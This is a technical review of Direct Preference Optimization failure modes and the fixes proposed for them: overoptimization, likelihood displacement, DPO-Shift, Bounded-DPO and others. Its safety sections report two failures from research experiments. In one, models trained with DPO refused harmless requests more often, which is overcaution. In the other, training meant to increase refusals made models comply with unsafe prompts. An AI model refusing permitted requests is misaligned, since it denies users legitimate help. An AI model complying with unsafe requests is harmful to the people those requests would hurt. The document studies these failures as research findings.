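Nguyen and colleagues correct for this with IS-DPO, which weights each pair of responses. They divide each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, then multiply the two ratios to get the weight. Pairs that the policy has become unlikely to generate get little weight, so training slows down by itself. They also limit extreme weights to keep training stable. In their summarization test, IS-DPO settled at a KL divergence of about 30.

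### Later tests on other models and in repeated rounds

The same team repeated the summarization experiment with Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and judged the outputs with a gold reward model. At β = 0.01, DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes humped curves as common in direct alignment algorithms.

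Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, used a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, again on Reddit summaries and at β = 0.01. They compared DPO with χPO and with their own SquaredPO, which replaces the KL penalty with another measure of distance. GPT-4 judged each trained model against the model it started from:

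| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

DPO's decline is large and well outside the error range. The rise before it is tiny because the starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, and no method improved it by much. SquaredPO avoided the decline in this test but hardly improved on the starting model.

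These results support the general shape of the 2024 curves at small β, but not a fixed peak at 25% of an epoch. In the 8-billion-parameter test, DPO was still slightly ahead of its starting model after a full epoch, and Zephyr improved over three epochs at β = 0.1. None of these experiments used a model above 8 billion parameters, and larger Pythia models declined less, so the curves may overstate the decline for much larger models.

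Iterative training gives a partly contrary result. Fu and Xue (*TPMM-DPO*, 2026) ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After each round, the current policy generated new responses, a reward model ranked them, and the policy became the reference for the next round. They also swapped the labels on some pairs to imitate noisy data. The table gives win rates against the SFT model.

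| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |

Quality rose in all three rounds when the labels were clean, but fell in the third when 10% of them were swapped. That drop is small for a test of 1,000 prompts, but the win rate on prompts from a different dataset also fell, from 57.4% to 51.1%. Fresh responses and a new reference policy may postpone the decline if the labels are good. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes, and three rounds are too few to show whether quality would eventually decline with clean labels too.

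### Choosing a checkpoint

The usual training statistics are a poor guide to when to stop training. Besides the loss, teams often track implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss predicted win rate no better, whereas in pretraining a lower loss usually indicates a better model.

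The loss can fall substantially with little change in output quality, because it weights each pair equally, however rarely the policy would write either response. Suppose a policy writes a certain rejected response once in a thousand answers, and training makes that response a thousand times rarer. If nothing else changes much, the margin grows by 0.69 at β = 0.1. Starting from a margin of zero, the loss for that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.41, yet at most one answer in a thousand is different.

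Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that only a form of win rate accounts for both what people prefer and how often the model writes each response. They also prove that lowering the DPO loss does not necessarily raise the win rate, and they recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate.

Finding the best checkpoint means saving checkpoints from early in the first epoch, generating answers to held-out prompts with each, and having a judge compare those answers with one fixed opponent's. The comparison should include several values of β, since β and training time both affect how far the policy moves. The winning checkpoint then needs a second test on new prompts, because its score may be partly luck. If five equally good checkpoints each had an independent error of 3 points, the one with the highest score would appear 3 to 4 points better than it was. Generating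 the answers takes extra computation, but far less than reinforcement learning.

### Adding a supervised loss

Another remedy is to keep training the policy to imitate the preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call this Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). Its loss for one pair is

L_RPO = L_DPO − ηβ log π_θ(y_w|x)

where η sets the strength of the added SFT loss.

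The loss is derived from a cautious rule for choosing a policy. Many reward functions fit the same preference data but assign different rewards to responses that the data do not cover. The rule selects the policy that does best under an unfavourable reward function, one that fits the labels reasonably well but gives the policy's answers a low reward compared with a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. The policy then gains little from responses without support in the data, because the unfavourable reward function can score them low.

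The algebra behind DPO simplifies this search over reward functions. For any reward function, the best policy π has a reward minus KL penalty of β log Z(x), and the baseline response has a reward of β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Subtracting the second from the first cancels log Z(x) and leaves −β log(π/π_ref) for the baseline response. Since π_ref is fixed, minimizing this means raising the probability of the baseline response, as an SFT loss does.

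Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall relative to any policy that the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. This result does not require the data to cover poor responses. The proof assumes that the family of reward functions behaves much like a convex set, which is true of linear models but not necessarily of large neural networks.

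In one toy example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the training data is a single pair in which the first response is preferred to the second. DPO reaches its lowest loss once the second response has zero probability, even if the third gets half the probability. Adding an SFT loss on the preferred response prevents this by moving all the probability to the first response. If the label were wrong, it would move all the probability to the second response instead.

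They also argue that the SFT loss changes the direction of each pair's gradient, while changing β only rescales it. With their setting of η = 0.005, the formula gives the SFT gradient only 1% of the DPO gradient's weight at the start of training. The two weights are equal at a margin of about 5.3, so the added loss acts mainly on pairs that the model already orders well.

The experiments followed two Zephyr training recipes with models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time in one and 54% in the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples and has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither is convincing alone, though RPO also scored slightly higher on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. Liu and colleagues measured overoptimization by the drop in the probability of the preferred responses, and the SFT loss directly raises that probability. They did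 not plot quality against KL divergence, so their results do not show that RPO stops quality from peaking and then declining.

In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, RPO's output quality still peaked and then declined on the summarization task at β = 0.01. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset at β = 0.05, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to the dataset's preferred responses 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. RPO did better than DPO in a separate comparison in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, where it beat the 7-billion-parameter reference model 70.6% of the time, compared with 65.9% for DPO.

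The quality of the preferred responses may explain part of the disagreement. On the dialogue dataset, DPO's answers already beat those responses about 70% of the time, so an SFT loss trains the policy to imitate text that is usually worse than its own.

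## Preferred responses that become less likely

During DPO training, the preferred response often loses probability along with the rejected one, and the margin between them grows only because the rejected response's probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Adding an SFT loss on the preferred responses counteracts it.

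### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Under their definition, displacement occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. A model can still rank every preferred response above its rejected partner after displacement, and often does. Pipano and colleagues describe a more extreme form, in which the probabilities of both responses fall towards zero.

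The probability that the preferred response loses has to go to other responses. Razin and colleagues consider this displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the preferred one, for example because they express the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. Some of the probability may well go to paraphrases. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a test in which a single training step on a pair also raised the likelihood of lightly reworded versions of the preferred response.

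The harm also depends on the task. An open-ended question has many good answers, so the probability lost by the preferred response has a fair chance of moving to another good one. Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement is catastrophic for maths problems, which have few correct solutions. Several groups had already found that DPO tends to lower scores on maths and reasoning benchmarks.

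### Why both probabilities fall

A DPO update pushes the preferred response up, so it is not obvious how that response can lose probability. The explanation is that both responses share the same parameters. Write s_w and s_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, each a list with one number per parameter. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction s_w − s_l. For a small step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

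preferred: ‖s_w‖² − ⟨s_w, s_l⟩

rejected: ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − ‖s_l‖²

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖a‖² is the inner product of a with itself. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes these equations to about a dozen preference losses.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with s_w = (1, 1) and s_l = (3, 1). Then ‖s_w‖² = 2, ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ = 4 and ‖s_l‖² = 10. The log-probability of the preferred response changes by 2 − 4 = −2, and that of the rejected response by 4 − 10 = −6. Both fall, but the gap between them widens by 4.

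The preferred response loses probability whenever ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is larger than ‖s_w‖². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient, s_l, to be longer than s_w. If the gradients were identical, they would cancel and neither response's probability would change.

Improbable text tends to have a larger gradient, because the gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks to zero as the token becomes certain. Training makes the rejected response less probable, so its gradient can grow over time, and the preferred response's probability may start to fall only later in training. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred response's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected one's fell throughout.

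### One prompt and one-token answers

Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training pairs, long responses, or the SFT phase before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this ten times with different prompts and averaged the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during each run.

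| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
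| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

The size of a drop in probability is a poor guide to the harm it does. The largest drop in the table was harmless. Llama's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained probability were the same word in lower case or with a space in front. Gemma's probability of "No" fell by only 0.21, but some of that went to the opposite answer. Displacement also occurred with IPO and in base models that had no SFT phase.

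Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because of how a language model scores tokens. The network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token has its own vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden embedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

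Suppose "No" has the vector (−2, 0), "Never" has (−3, 1) and "Yes" has (2, 0). The hidden embedding then moves in the direction (−2, 0) − (−3, 1) = (1, −1), and the three scores change as follows:

| Token | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 |
| No | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| Never | (−3, 1) | −4 |

"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", which is all the loss measures, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. The subtraction cancels most of the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share, and the remaining direction points away from "Never" and towards "Yes".

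The same step also changes the vectors of "No" and "Never", which always favours "No". Displacement occurs when the change in the hidden embedding outweighs this effect. Razin and colleagues prove that in this one-token setting, the preferred answer would never lose probability if the hidden embedding stayed fixed.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

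CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected response. The formula has the same form as the condition for displacement above, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the preferred response.

The score simplifies their exact result, in which each pair of token positions has its own coefficient. They found that these coefficients are mostly positive in real models and set them all to one. Their theory also assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it describes only the change at a given moment.

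Suppose the prompt's hidden embedding is (1, 0). The preferred and rejected responses both start from this embedding, because the model predicts their first tokens from the prompt alone. The preferred response has two tokens, and the model predicts the second from the embedding (0, 1), so H_w = (1, 1) and ‖H_w‖² = 2. The table compares the preferred response with three possible rejected responses.

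| Embeddings of rejected response | H_l | CHES | Length-normalized CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0), (2, 1), (1, 0) | (4, 1) | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0), (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 − 2 = −2 | −0.50 |

The score in the last row is negative, so the preferred response is predicted to gain probability. In the middle row, an extra token raises the plain score from 2 to 3 by adding another positive term. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-rated responses, so pairs with a long rejected response tend to score high. The length-normalized version corrects for this by dividing the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the preferred response's length.

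To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked all the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model with DPO on each subset separately. In every model tested, the higher the subset's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and the preferred responses in the lowest-scoring subsets became more likely. Two other measures of similarity, the edit distance between the two responses and the inner product of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

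Computing the CHES score takes one pass of the model over the dataset, which requires much less compute than training. But the score only predicts whether the preferred response will become less likely. Whether that does any harm depends on which responses become more likely instead, and Razin and colleagues could not say in general which ones do.

### Refusal training that reduces refusals

They therefore turned to a task in which good and bad answers are easy to tell apart. They tried to make two chat models that already had some safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more of the unsafe prompts in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, a reward model decided between two responses of the same type, and nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

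DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

The models already refused most prompts, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training on such a pair is like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Lowering the probability of the dispreferred refusal also lowered the probability of the preferred one, and answers that complied with the request became more likely. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two compliant answers, reduced the refusal rate about as much as training on all the data.

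Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which raised refusal rates above their starting values. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding an SFT loss on the full dataset also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. A different dataset, with human-labelled responses from a variety of models, caused no displacement.

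Discarding at least 85% of the data is a large loss, but it was acceptable here because the model had to learn one simple distinction, which pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer already express. The judge's labels alone would identify those pairs without CHES scores. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering is useful for general chat, where comparisons are often meant to capture small differences in quality. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs of similar responses can still carry useful information even if a margin-based loss handles them badly.

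Displacement does not always make a model less safe. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, taught base models from eight families to follow instructions, then trained them on a public safety dataset. In the model they tracked, DPO made the preferred responses much less likely. Across the models, DPO still gave some of the best protection against harmful requests, though it also led to more refusals of harmless requests and worse answers. The contrast with Llama-3-8B-Instruct probably comes from the training pairs. That model learned mostly from comparisons between two of its own refusals, whereas these models had no earlier safety training and learned from a broader dataset.

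### Nearly identical pairs and DPO-Positive

According to Razin and colleagues, *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) had shown in controlled settings that displacement can occur when the two responses in a pair differ by only a few edits. Two solutions to a maths problem that differ in one digit are a typical case. Up to that digit, the tokens and their contexts are the same, so their log-probabilities cancel in the margin and contribute nothing to the update. After it, training raises the probability of the same tokens in one context and lowers it in another that is almost identical. If the text after the wrong digit is less probable than the text after the correct one, its gradient is usually larger, so the decrease outweighs the increase.

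Public datasets contain many such pairs. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from UltraFeedback that prefers "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" to "Dan got coke out of the cooler." In another, both responses are the single word "Female." That pair is harmless because identical responses always have a margin of zero and produce no update. In the UltraFeedback test, the preferred response became more likely in most of the subsets chosen by edit distance, so a small number of edits does not cause displacement on its own.

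The remedy in *Smaug* was DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the preferred response is less probable than under the reference policy. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give its loss for one pair as

L = −log σ( r_w − r_l − λ · max(0, −r_w) )

where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 5 and β = 0.1, log-ratios of +2 and −3 keep their DPO loss of 0.47, while log-ratios of −20 and −25, which DPO treats as equally good, now give a loss of 9.5. While the penalty applies, it also multiplies the weight on the preferred response's gradient by 1 + λ relative to the rejected one's.

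Cho and colleagues object that the penalty does not remove the underlying problem, because the loss can still approach zero if the rejected response keeps losing probability while the preferred one stays slightly below its starting value. They add that the penalty matters only when the preferred response has a probability close to zero. The first point is correct, but the second depends on λ. In the example with λ = 5 and a preferred log-ratio of −20, the rejected log-ratio would have to fall to −120 just to return the loss to its starting value of 0.69.

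### The imbalance between the two gradients

Another explanation holds that the rejected response takes over the training. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three stages: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, DPO loses its ability to raise the preferred response, and probability disperses to responses outside the data. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities themselves and find that

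(∂L/∂π_l) / (∂L/∂π_w) = −π_w / π_l

If the preferred response has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one has 0.003, the loss is a hundred times as sensitive to the rejected probability as to the preferred one. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to it grows without limit, while the derivative with respect to the preferred probability approaches zero.

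The formula is correct but overstates the imbalance, because training adjusts the parameters rather than the probabilities directly. The gradient of a probability with respect to the parameters equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the small factor π_l cancels the large derivative. This leaves the DPO update given earlier, which puts the same weight on both log-probabilities. That weight shrinks as the margin grows. Any imbalance in the update must come from the lengths and directions of s_w and s_l.

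Yan and colleagues also argue that reward models avoid the problem because their loss has balanced gradients with respect to the two rewards. But DPO's gradients are just as balanced with respect to its implicit rewards. The relevant difference is that a reward model can score one response higher without making another less probable.

Their experiments show the sequence they describe. In a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, the preferred responses gained probability early in the 500 epochs of training and later lost it to responses that appeared in no preference pair. They acknowledge that the toy model exaggerates the effect, because it repeats the same few examples far more often than real training does.

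### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Yan and colleagues proposed Flex-DPO, which uses separate β values for the preferred and rejected responses and lowers the one for the rejected response. In a poem-writing task with the preferred β at 0.1, lowering the rejected β to about 0.08 helped, but lowering it much further did not. They suggest that when the rejected β is very small, the method moves towards simply imitating the preferred responses and loses the information in the comparisons.

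DPO-Shift does much the same thing with one factor, f, which multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward:

L = −log σ( r_w − f · r_l ), with f between 0 and 1

Yang and colleagues prove that, after a single step, the preferred response is more likely than under DPO if the two gradients have a positive inner product. The inner product was positive for 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs under a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B. The tradeoff is usually a smaller margin between the two responses.

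Even a value of f close to 1 can have a large effect over a whole run, because it penalizes a fall in the probability of both responses. Under DPO, log-ratios of −100 for the preferred response and −105 for the rejected one give the same margin as 0 and −5, which is 0.5 at β = 0.1. With f = 0.95, the first pair gives −0.025 and the second 0.475, so the loss is now higher when both responses become much less likely. The same arithmetic suggests why f must not exceed 1. At f = 1.05, two log-ratios of −100 give +0.5, so the model can lower the loss by making all its training text improbable. When Yang and colleagues tried that setting, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable responses.

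They trained two models on UltraFeedback with various fixed values of f. GPT-4o scored the answers on MT-Bench out of 10:

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f = 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

A strong reduction clearly hurts. The gains over DPO at f = 0.8 and 0.9 appear only for Llama, and they are smaller than the difference between the scores at 0.9 and 0.95, so they may be noise. Qwen's best score, 7.04, came from a schedule that raised f gradually from 0.95 to 1.

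DPO-Shift prevented most of the displacement. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how surprising a model finds a text, on held-out preferred responses. It was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with f = 0.95, so the DPO model gave each token of those responses, on average, about a quarter of the probability that the DPO-Shift model did. Yet neither model they trained scored higher on MT-Bench with DPO-Shift at f = 0.95 than with DPO, which is good evidence that displacement on general chat data is largely harmless. Yang and colleagues also report higher win rates for DPO-Shift than for DPO, but they told the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method that keeps the preferred responses likely.

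### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, limits how much a model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. In the loss, it replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture:

π_mix = λ · π_θ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l|x)

The mixture π_mix cannot fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability of the rejected response, even if the policy never produces that response. For a single pair, this also limits how far the preferred response's probability can fall. If training starts at the reference policy and every step lowers the loss, the ratio of π_θ(y_w|x) to π_mix cannot fall below its initial value, so π_θ(y_w|x) cannot fall below (1 − λ) times its initial value. With λ = 0.5, the preferred response keeps at least half its original probability.

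This guarantee has a drawback. At λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds only 0.07 to the margin, so nearly all further progress must come from making the preferred response more likely. The method then behaves much like supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and shares its weakness when those responses are poor. Cho and colleagues report that it outperformed DPO, DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT loss. They criticize the last of these as hard to tune. At β = 0.1, an SFT weight of 1 outweighs DPO's push on the preferred response at least tenfold, while in their plots of the loss, weights of 0.1 or less left DPO's behaviour almost unchanged.

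Chen and colleagues instead rebalance the two gradients at every step. Let d_w and d_l be the weights that a loss places on s_w and s_l, and let ρ be the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. If ρ is positive, the preferred response holds steady or rises while the rejected one holds steady or falls as long as

ρ · ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/ρ) · ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖

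Both responses fall below this range and rise above it. DPO always has d_w/d_l = 1. In the earlier example, with s_w = (1, 1) and s_l = (3, 1), the range runs from 2 to 2.5, so DPO lies below it. Their method, reward calibration, rescales the gradients so that the ratio becomes ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, which is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale and about 2.24 here. The preferred response then rises by 0.3 and the rejected one falls by 0.7. The gap widens by only about 1, compared with 4 under DPO, so keeping the preferred response from falling can slow learning from pairs like this one.

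Reward calibration adds little computation, because it estimates the gradient lengths from the model's output layer or last trainable adapter. With parameter-efficient training, a run on Mistral-7B took 11.4 hours instead of 11. Full training of a 410-million-parameter model took 59 minutes instead of 50.

The benchmark results vary widely. These are averages over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths:

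| Model | DPO | DPO with reward calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 45.3 |

Most of the 12-point gain on Mistral seems to come from fixing a failed run. Ordinary DPO scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of mostly four-choice science questions, which is roughly the score from guessing. The calibrated model scored 60.9%, but so did SimPO, another direct alignment algorithm, without calibration. Oddly, the failed run did almost as well as the calibrated one on grade-school maths (37.6% against 38.2%). On Qwen, where DPO already worked, the half-point gain is within the error. The strongest evidence for the method on open-ended text comes from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, for which calibration raised DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to about 71%.

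Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, puts a separate penalty on each response's distance from the reference policy:

L = −log σ( log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) + τ ) + β · Σ log cosh( log-ratio / 2 )

The penalty adds one term for each of the two responses. Each term is zero when the log-ratio is zero and grows steadily in either direction, so the penalty is large when both log-ratios fall far below zero. Log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a penalty of 1.3β, while −20 and −25 give 21β. The pull towards the reference policy levels off for large log-ratios, so the penalty cannot overwhelm the rest of the loss at moderate β.

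In their tests, Suan protected against harmful requests almost as well as DPO, without DPO's loss of answer quality or extra refusals, and it avoided the steep fall in the likelihood of preferred responses. However, they chose Suan's settings through their own experiments and ran DPO with published defaults, so part of Suan's advantage may come from tuning. DPO's answer quality collapsed at β = 0.01 in the same study, which fits the earlier evidence that DPO becomes fragile when it is only weakly constrained to stay close to the reference policy.

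### Whether a fall is to be expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, reply that a fall in the preferred responses is often what the mathematics predicts. If responses come from the reference policy, their average implicit reward is

average of β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The log-ratio of a response is the log of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. Averaged over responses sampled from the reference, it equals minus a KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average starts at zero and falls as soon as the policy changes. Suppose the reference gives each of two responses a probability of 50%, and training shifts them to 80% for the better one and 20% for the other. The log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, and their average is −0.22, even though the policy now writes the better response more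 often.

The usual recipe fine-tunes the reference policy on the preferred responses, so these responses resemble samples from it. Their average log-ratio should then fall too. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries. When they ran SFT first, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

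Outputs can improve while the margin grows and preferred responses become less likely, although a growing margin does not establish that they improved. In the DPO-Shift experiments, Yang and colleagues found that the average likelihood of held-out preferred responses fell during DPO, while Llama's MT-Bench score rose from 5.64 to 6.51. A moderate fall is therefore no reason to stop training a chat model whose reference policy was trained on the preferred responses.

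The argument depends on how well the reference policy has learned the preferred responses. If it fits them poorly, a better policy can make them more likely on average. Razin and colleagues observed displacement in base models that had not undergone SFT, so SFT is not a necessary cause.

The equation also does not justify arbitrarily large drops. It makes the average drop in log-probability equal to the divergence from the reference policy, so a very large drop means that the policy has moved very far. In the one-prompt experiment, the reference policy gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99. The equation would also have held if training had raised that to 0.999, so it cannot explain a drop to 0.03. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues themselves warn that lowering the likelihood of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses" could cause overfitting.

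The reply fails most clearly when the responses that gain probability are worse, because the equation describes how much probability moves but not which responses gain it. In the refusal experiment, the models had written both responses in every pair, so some fall in the probability of the preferred responses was to be expected. But that probability went to answers that complied with unsafe requests, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused less than half as often as before.

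## Probability that moves to responses outside the data

When the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, the probability they lose must go to other responses, and the DPO loss contains no term for those. A dataset usually contains two rated responses per prompt, out of more than 10^112 possible responses of just 24 tokens. Many policies therefore reach the same loss, and some of them put most of their probability on unrated responses. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

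The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can also fall while both responses become more likely, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out.

### One pair and three responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a very small example. There is no prompt and there are only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data consist of one pair that prefers A to B. If the trained policy gives A probability a and B probability b, the reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

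L = log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

The DPO loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not. The policies (1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.9) both meet this condition, though the second produces the unrated response C nine times as often as the preferred one. RLHF cannot produce the second policy, because it multiplies each reference probability by a factor and C's reference probability is zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies RLHF can find are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

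That conclusion depends on the zero. DPO's derivation assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability, and in this example the log-ratio of C would be log(0.9/0), which is infinite. Suppose instead that the reference policy is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). The formula for the loss does not change, so all three policies in this table still have a loss of zero:

| Policy (A, B, C) | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference | Reward of C minus reward of A that leads RLHF to this policy at β = 0.1 |
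|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0, 0.02) | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0, 0.9) | 0 | 3.89 | 0.61 |
| (0.0001, 0, 0.9999) | 0 | 4.60 | 1.31 |

The claim about RLHF is false, although the tie between good and bad policies still holds. A reward model that scores A far above B fits the pair whatever score it gives C. If it scores C 0.61 higher than A, RLHF also puts 90% of the probability on C.

RLHF still has two safeguards against raising C's probability that DPO lacks for responses outside its pairs. The reward model scores C, and the KL penalty applies to the policy's own text. If the reward model scores C the same as A, RLHF produces the policy in the top row, which is also the zero-loss policy closest to the reference. The difference matters most for very improbable text. If C started at 10^-20 instead of 0.01, a reward model would have to score it about 4.8 higher than A for RLHF to bring it to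 90%, while the DPO loss would still be zero with C at 90%.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the result. The proof assumes that every response has a positive reference probability, that no response appears in more than one pair, and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, a policy minimizes the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a positive probability, however small. The value of β affects how quickly training approaches such a policy, but not which policies minimize the loss.

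### Contradictory labels and the null space

Policies can tie for the lowest loss even when the labels are not one-sided. Rafailov and colleagues, in their work on overoptimization, also use three responses, but with two contradictory labels: A is preferred to B in one, and B to A in the other. The loss is lowest when A and B have equal implicit rewards. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probabilities, any policy that also does so minimizes the loss, whether it is (0.5, 0.5, 0) or (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). In the limit, the policy is (0, 0, 1) and never produces either of the rated responses.

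DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference, where the updates from these two labels are equal and opposite, so an actual run would get no net push away from its starting point. The example therefore shows which policies the loss allows, but it can't be used to predict which one training would reach.

Rafailov and colleagues generalize it with a table that has one row for each pair and one column for every possible response to every prompt. Each row has +1 in the column of the preferred response, −1 in the column of the rejected one, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying each entry in a row by the log-ratio of the matching response and adding the results gives the preferred log-ratio minus the rejected one. The loss depends only on these differences, so any change to the log-ratios that preserves all of them also preserves the loss. Such changes make up the table's null space. The table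 for their summarization dataset has 92,000 rows and far more columns, so its null space is very large.

Subtracting 5 from both log-ratios in a pair leaves the DPO loss unchanged but makes both responses about 150 times less likely. The lost probability must move to unrated responses because the total is always one. The loss does not affect how it is divided among them, since they appear in no preference pair.

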